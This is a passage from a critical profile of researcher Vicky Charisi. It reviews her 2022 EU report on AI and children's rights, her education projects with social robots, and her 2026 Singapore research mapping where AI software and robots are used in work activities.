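The word "valuable" makes AI minimisation difficult to apply. A company will say its product is valuable, and so may a child who enjoys it. The report acknowledges that researchers do not yet know which purposes are valuable for children, and it does not say who should decide. Until somebody decides, the principle can prompt useful questions, but a regulator could not enforce it as a rule.

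The report recommends that children help shape both technology and policy, and gives the Haru pilot as an example. On conflicting rights, it points out that restricting children's use of AI to protect their privacy may keep them out of public debate, while using AI to make the internet safer for them may require large-scale collection of their data. It recommends that regulators consider the full range of rights and find the right compromise. This is sensible, but the report gives no method for finding one. A regulator would first need to know whether some rights matter more than others, which the report lists as a question for future research.

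### Who cared about transparency?

The report found that policymakers gave transparency the lowest priority, while researchers and young people considered it important. This would be worrying if true, because policymakers write the rules on what companies must disclose.

The evidence is very thin. The researchers sorted 28 questions from policymakers, 22 from the expert workshops and 35 topics from young people into themes, then compared the shares. None of the groups ranked the themes. The smallest share among the policymakers' questions was 3.6%, or one question. In the expert group, transparency appears to account for three of the 22 questions. The difference between one question and three could easily arise by chance, or because one workshop participant was especially interested in the subject.

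The number of questions policymakers ask about a topic is also a poor guide to their priorities. Charisi and colleagues suggest that policymakers take less interest in topics where research is at an early stage. But officials may equally have asked little about transparency because they thought it was settled. It was already one of the Commission's seven requirements for trustworthy AI, and the data protection rules covered part of it. The finding is best treated as a reason to ask policymakers directly about their priorities.

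The young people complained about privacy policies that children cannot understand, and one asked whether anybody can refuse data collection and still use an app. They suggested a notice, like the cookie alerts on websites, to tell users when AI is being used. They also wanted designers to assess the risks to children before releasing a product. They said little about robots, which they still considered science fiction.

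### The missing younger children, and the arrival of chatbots

The 18 young people came from nine European countries and were aged 14 to 20, according to a companion volume with the same main title, the Joint Research Centre's *Artificial Intelligence and the Rights of the Child* (2022). The children in Charisi's Haru experiments were between 5 and 11, and those in her earlier music study were younger on average. The policy work therefore drew on the views of teenagers, while most of her experimental evidence concerns children too young to be on the panel. At least three panellists were 18 or over and therefore not children under the UN definition, although the report's conclusion describes the group as legally children.

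The ten who attended the JRC workshop had served as youth ambassadors for a European online safety programme, so they were probably better informed and more worried about privacy than their classmates.

Charisi and colleagues acknowledge much of this. They say that their groups were small and possibly biased by background, that younger children are not fully represented, and that the perspective is Northern and Western. They add that their reviews covered only a selection of policies and technologies and left out industry. Leaving out industry matters because the report asks companies to change how they design products.

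The report is also limited by its date. It appeared in June 2022, five months before the release of ChatGPT, so its section on conversational agents mainly concerns voice assistants and simple chatbots, which typically failed by misinterpreting what a child said. Modern chatbots usually interpret children correctly, and they can write an essay, give a fluent wrong answer or keep up an intimate conversation for hours. The report's warnings about excessive trust and disclosure apply even more to these chatbots, but it has no specific advice on homework or AI companions. One of its research questions, about what happens to children when they hand over cognitive tasks to AI, is still very relevant.

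### What became of the report

AI Watch's *Examining artificial intelligence technologies through the lens of children's rights* (2022), the JRC's own announcement, said that the findings were meant to support the EU's strategies on children's rights and on a better internet for children, as well as the proposed AI Act. The Commission had proposed the Act more than a year earlier, in April 2021, and the proposal already included a clause requiring providers of high-risk systems to consider whether children were likely to use them or be affected by them. The report could not have been the source of that clause, because it quotes it.

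The Council of Europe has cited the report, which suggests that people working on children's rights have read it, but not that it changed any decision. The earlier pilot's influence is better documented. UNICEF published the final version of its guidance in November 2021, and according to Charisi and colleagues, the pilots helped to improve it. The JRC and Honda team was one of several that took part, so its share of the credit is probably modest.

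## After the Commission: Harvard, Singapore and the present role

Charisi left the JRC in 2024, two years after the report on children's rights. She probably left by the end of that summer, because the Berkman Klein Center (2024) announced that its new fellows, including her, would start on 1 September.

Harvard appointed her for the 2024–2025 academic year, and the fellowship probably ended with it. MIT's profile of her and the newer of her two iMerc biographies both list it as a current position, but Harvard's own lists suggest otherwise. The Berkman Klein Center's report for 2025 presented three fellows for the following year, of whom only Jim Cowie was continuing from Charisi's cohort. The center's *BKC Announces New Fellows for Spring 2026* (2026) adds a spring intake to the same three names and does not include Charisi. Its *BKC Welcomes 2026-27 Fellows* (2026) names only the newcomers,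 so it can't rule out a return. Some of her cohort stayed on as faculty associates. A looser tie of that kind would explain why the biographies still mention Harvard, though they may just be out of date.

It is less clear when she started the Singapore job. The earliest dated evidence is a March 2026 research paper that gives her SMART address. The paper was a large project and she was one of its four lead authors, so she had probably joined by the end of 2025.

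### Global citizenship education

At Harvard, Charisi planned to develop a framework for using AI in global citizenship education, which teaches pupils to take an active part in making their communities and the wider world more peaceful and fair. UNESCO, the UN's education and culture agency, promotes this kind of teaching. According to her Berkman Klein Center profile, she would approach the subject from the perspectives of research, policy and industry, and take account of children's rights in the design and use of the technology.

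Her work with schools began before the fellowship. According to the iMerc biography from her JRC years, she started and coordinated a project on the subject with schools in Europe, Australia, Africa, Asia and the United States. The fullest public account is her June 2024 article in Diplomatic Courier, *Can artificial intelligence transform global citizenship education*, which covers only Tokyo and Bududa, Uganda.

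Pupils there took part in two studies. One, about fairness, is almost certainly the pilot that Charisi ran with Honda for UNICEF. In the other, the same classes discussed problems in their own areas in relation to the UN's Sustainable Development Goals. The two classes had different priorities for the future. Charisi also reports "imbalanced social power dynamics" during the sessions but doesn't say what form they took. She concludes that a video link between two classrooms may not be enough and that content generated to suit the exchange could improve it.

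The article only proposes uses for AI. Charisi suggests that it could help distant classes work together on equal terms, tailor material to each pupil and deal with cultural differences. She wants it to address existing gaps in teaching. Schools in low- and middle-income countries teach global citizenship less often than schools elsewhere, and one teacher in four worldwide does not feel ready to teach it or related themes.

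The weak part of Charisi's article is the step from those problems to AI as the solution. If the classes were those from the fairness pilot, Tokyo's high-school pupils may have dominated the Ugandans because they were older. Matching the classes by age would be cheaper than new software, and training might help an unprepared teacher more than AI would. One AI program can serve many schools at once, but the schools with the least global citizenship teaching often have the fewest computers. The article starts from the problem, as her 2022 report advised, but doesn't compare AI with other solutions.

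No published framework from the fellowship has turned up, and neither have results from the schools on the other continents. Related work without Charisi's name on it continues at R-House, a robotics laboratory at Indiana University that uses Haru as a go-between for classes in different countries. *Adding More Value Than Work* (Yi, Capello and colleagues, 2026) describes two rounds of workshops in which teachers designed intercultural activities with robots. Randy Gomez and Selma Šabanović, who co-wrote the paper, also wrote the 2021 framework on robots and rights with Charisi. The researchers turned to teachers because it was unclear how schools could fit such a robot into ordinary lessons, a practical question that Charisi's article leaves open.

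### The group in Singapore

At SMART, Charisi belongs to the research group Mens, Manus and Machina (M3S), whose name adds "machine" to MIT's motto, "mind and hand". The group launched in July 2023 to study the social and institutional problems that come with AI, according to SMART's *Mens, Manus and Machina (M3S) IRG*. The programme is to run for five years on a grant that SMART described only as "multi-million-dollar". It began with 17 MIT professors and researchers from several Singaporean institutions, including the computer scientist Archan Misra of Singapore Management University (SMU), a co-lead investigator.

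Her own team works on how to divide tasks between people and machines. M3S's *T6. Designing and Allocating Tasks in Human-Machine Teams* lists Thomas Malone at the head of its investigators. Malone directs research at MIT on collective intelligence, or how groups of people and computers can act intelligently together. The other investigators are Marcelo Ang and Bryan Low of the National University of Singapore, and Daniela Rus and Sanjay Sarma of MIT. SMART's recruitment notice for the project, *Research Engineer (Designing human-AI teams) (SS)*, gives the aim as finding out how AI can augment people instead of replacing them.

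### A map of where people use AI

*Where can AI be used?* (Cai, YeckehZaare and colleagues, March 2026) is the main public result of Charisi's time there. It presents a classification of work activities and counts how much AI software and how many robots exist for each. Charisi is one of four authors who contributed equally, and Malone is the last author.

They started from O\*NET, a database in which the US Department of Labor describes more than 900 occupations through about 20,000 activities. Many of these are bundles. "Acquire, distribute, and store supplies" is a single task in O\*NET, but a robot that can put boxes on a shelf may be unable to order them. Cai and colleagues took the bundles apart and rearranged the pieces:

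1. A language model split the entries into pairs of a verb and an object, such as "store supplies". This produced 40,825 pairs, of which 15,989 were different.
2. The model gave each verb a definition from WordNet, a database of word meanings. This separates making a list from making a customer feel welcome.
3. The researchers used WordNet's links between general and specific verbs to arrange the activities into family trees.
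4. Two of the authors, with help from language models, corrected the trees. They moved typing out of "write", for example, because typing is a physical action and a person can type random characters.

The top three branches are acting on information ("Think"), acting on physical objects ("Do") and acting with other people or activities ("Interact"). The trees allow what programmers call inheritance. If AI can do a general activity, such as writing, it can probably do the more specific kinds below it, such as writing a report, unless there is a reason for an exception.

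The team then sorted 13,275 AI applications from an online catalogue into the trees, along with the 20.8 million robots that the International Federation of Robotics counted as installed in 2024, and estimated the market value of both. The columns add up to more than 100% because some activities, such as passing on information, belong to two branches.

| Branch | AI applications | Robots | Combined market value |
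|--|--|--|--|
| Think | 92% | 2% | 72% |
| Do | 0% | 89% | 12% |
| Interact | 32% | 11% | 48% |

Use is very uneven. 1.6% of activities account for more than 60% of the market value, and 76.7% of the robots clean floors. Software has also spread to new activities more slowly than the number of applications has grown. Cai and colleagues write in one place that coverage grew by a factor of 1.2 between 2022 and 2024, and in another that it more than doubled. The two figures are consistent only if the first means an increase of 120%.

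The paper's findings on social robots are the closest to Charisi's earlier research. After cleaning and garden work, the most common robot activities are dealing with clients, teaching and providing companionship. Together they account for almost 3% of installations, or roughly 600,000 machines in one year. According to the paper, such robots are meant to improve on software by adding a physical presence and emotional engagement, though this stated purpose is not evidence that they teach well.

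### What the counts can and cannot predict

Cai and colleagues present their map as a rough prediction of where AI can be used, which is a lot to infer from their data. A catalogue of applications records what developers thought they could sell. Each application also counts under only one primary activity, so a general chatbot that people use for hundreds of tasks adds no more to the software count than a tool that writes slogans. The robot figures exclude military robots and driverless passenger cars, so driving looks less open to automation than it is.

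In a small check of the sorting, seven of the authors classified 30 applications by hand, and the software agreed with them about as well as they agreed with one another. People outside the team might have classified the applications differently.

Inheritance is the most useful idea in the paper and also the riskiest. Cai and colleagues give the example of a robot that can put clothes on someone. Their system lists dressing patients, children, shop mannequins and corpses as possible uses. The list is helpful for deciding where to look but poor as a prediction, because a robot that dresses a mannequin safely might injure a child who wriggles or gets frightened. Researchers can enter such exceptions, but someone has to think of them first. Cai and colleagues have left testing their predictions for later work. They also do not yet distinguish AI that replaces a worker from AI that helps one,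 although that distinction is central to the project in Singapore.

Sartor, Seamans and Thompson (2026) used a different method in *How exposed is work to robotics?*. They scored how closely 16 robot capabilities, such as grasping objects and crossing rough ground, relate to the human abilities that 774 occupations require. Pile-driver operators were the most exposed and university teachers of foreign languages the least. Sartor and colleagues call their scores an upper bound because they ignore cost, regulation and whether the robots work yet. The counts by Cai and colleagues are closer to a lower bound because they cover only existing products. The low rank of these university teachers does not contradict the sales of teaching robots, since a family can buy one without any lecturer losing work.

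### The other two publications of 2026

MIT's profile lists a paper for ICRA 2026, a large international robotics conference, titled "The RoboAtlas: Mapping the Global Robotics Landscape". Jiacheng Zhang, a master's student at the National University of Singapore, is the first of eight authors, Charisi is third, and Malone is again last. The entry has no abstract, but judging by the title, the paper surveys robots around the world. Such a survey would meet a need identified by Cai and colleagues for a finer classification of robots than the industry's own.

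The third item is a policy brief published by the European Union. The profile doesn't give its title or authors, so its subject and Charisi's role in it are unknown. If she wrote or co-wrote it, she was still providing evidence to EU policymakers two years after leaving the Commission.

### From children to people in general

In 2024, Harvard introduced Charisi as a researcher on AI and children's development. MIT now says she studies the effect of AI on human development "at an individual, organizational and societal level", with a focus on robots and other AI that has a body. That description doesn't mention children, but the newer iMerc biography still lists early childhood among her interests. She still works on robots and advises policymakers, as she did in her earlier jobs.

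Charisi's work has changed more in scale than in subject. For the music study, she and her colleagues watched a few children closely. The Singapore team sorted thousands of products but didn't watch anyone use them, so its counts can't show how a robot affects the person using it.

Charisi appears to have published no signed article or interview on children and AI in 2025 or 2026, so the 2024 article is the latest statement of her own views. In it she calls for AI in schools to respect pupils' privacy, safety and agency, and for the people responsible to be accountable. Cai and colleagues raise a related concern in the 2026 paper, where they ask whether AI that advises people on personal problems, as a therapist would, needs an equivalent of a professional code of conduct. They don't discuss children separately.

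### Professional roles

Charisi's service roles come from biographies that she or her employers supplied, and only some of them are recent.

| Role | Source | Date of source |
|--|--|--|
| Chair, IEEE task force on human-robot interaction | iMerc, older biography | JRC years |
| Associate editor, *International Journal of Child-Computer Interaction* | iMerc, older biography | JRC years |
| Projects with UNICEF, the UN crime and justice institute (UNICRI) and the UN telecommunications agency (ITU) | Berkman Klein Center | 2024 |
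| Advisory boards, including the IEEE task force and the UN Centre for AI and Robotics | MIT | 2026 |

The task force belongs to the IEEE's Computational Intelligence Society and deals with robots that learn and develop. MIT's wording, that she "serves as a chair in multiple advisory boards", leaves unclear which boards she chairs and which she only sits on. The journal is missing from the newer biographies, so she may have given up the editorship. Their publication count, "more than 60", is the same as in the older one, which suggests that nobody has updated it for some time.
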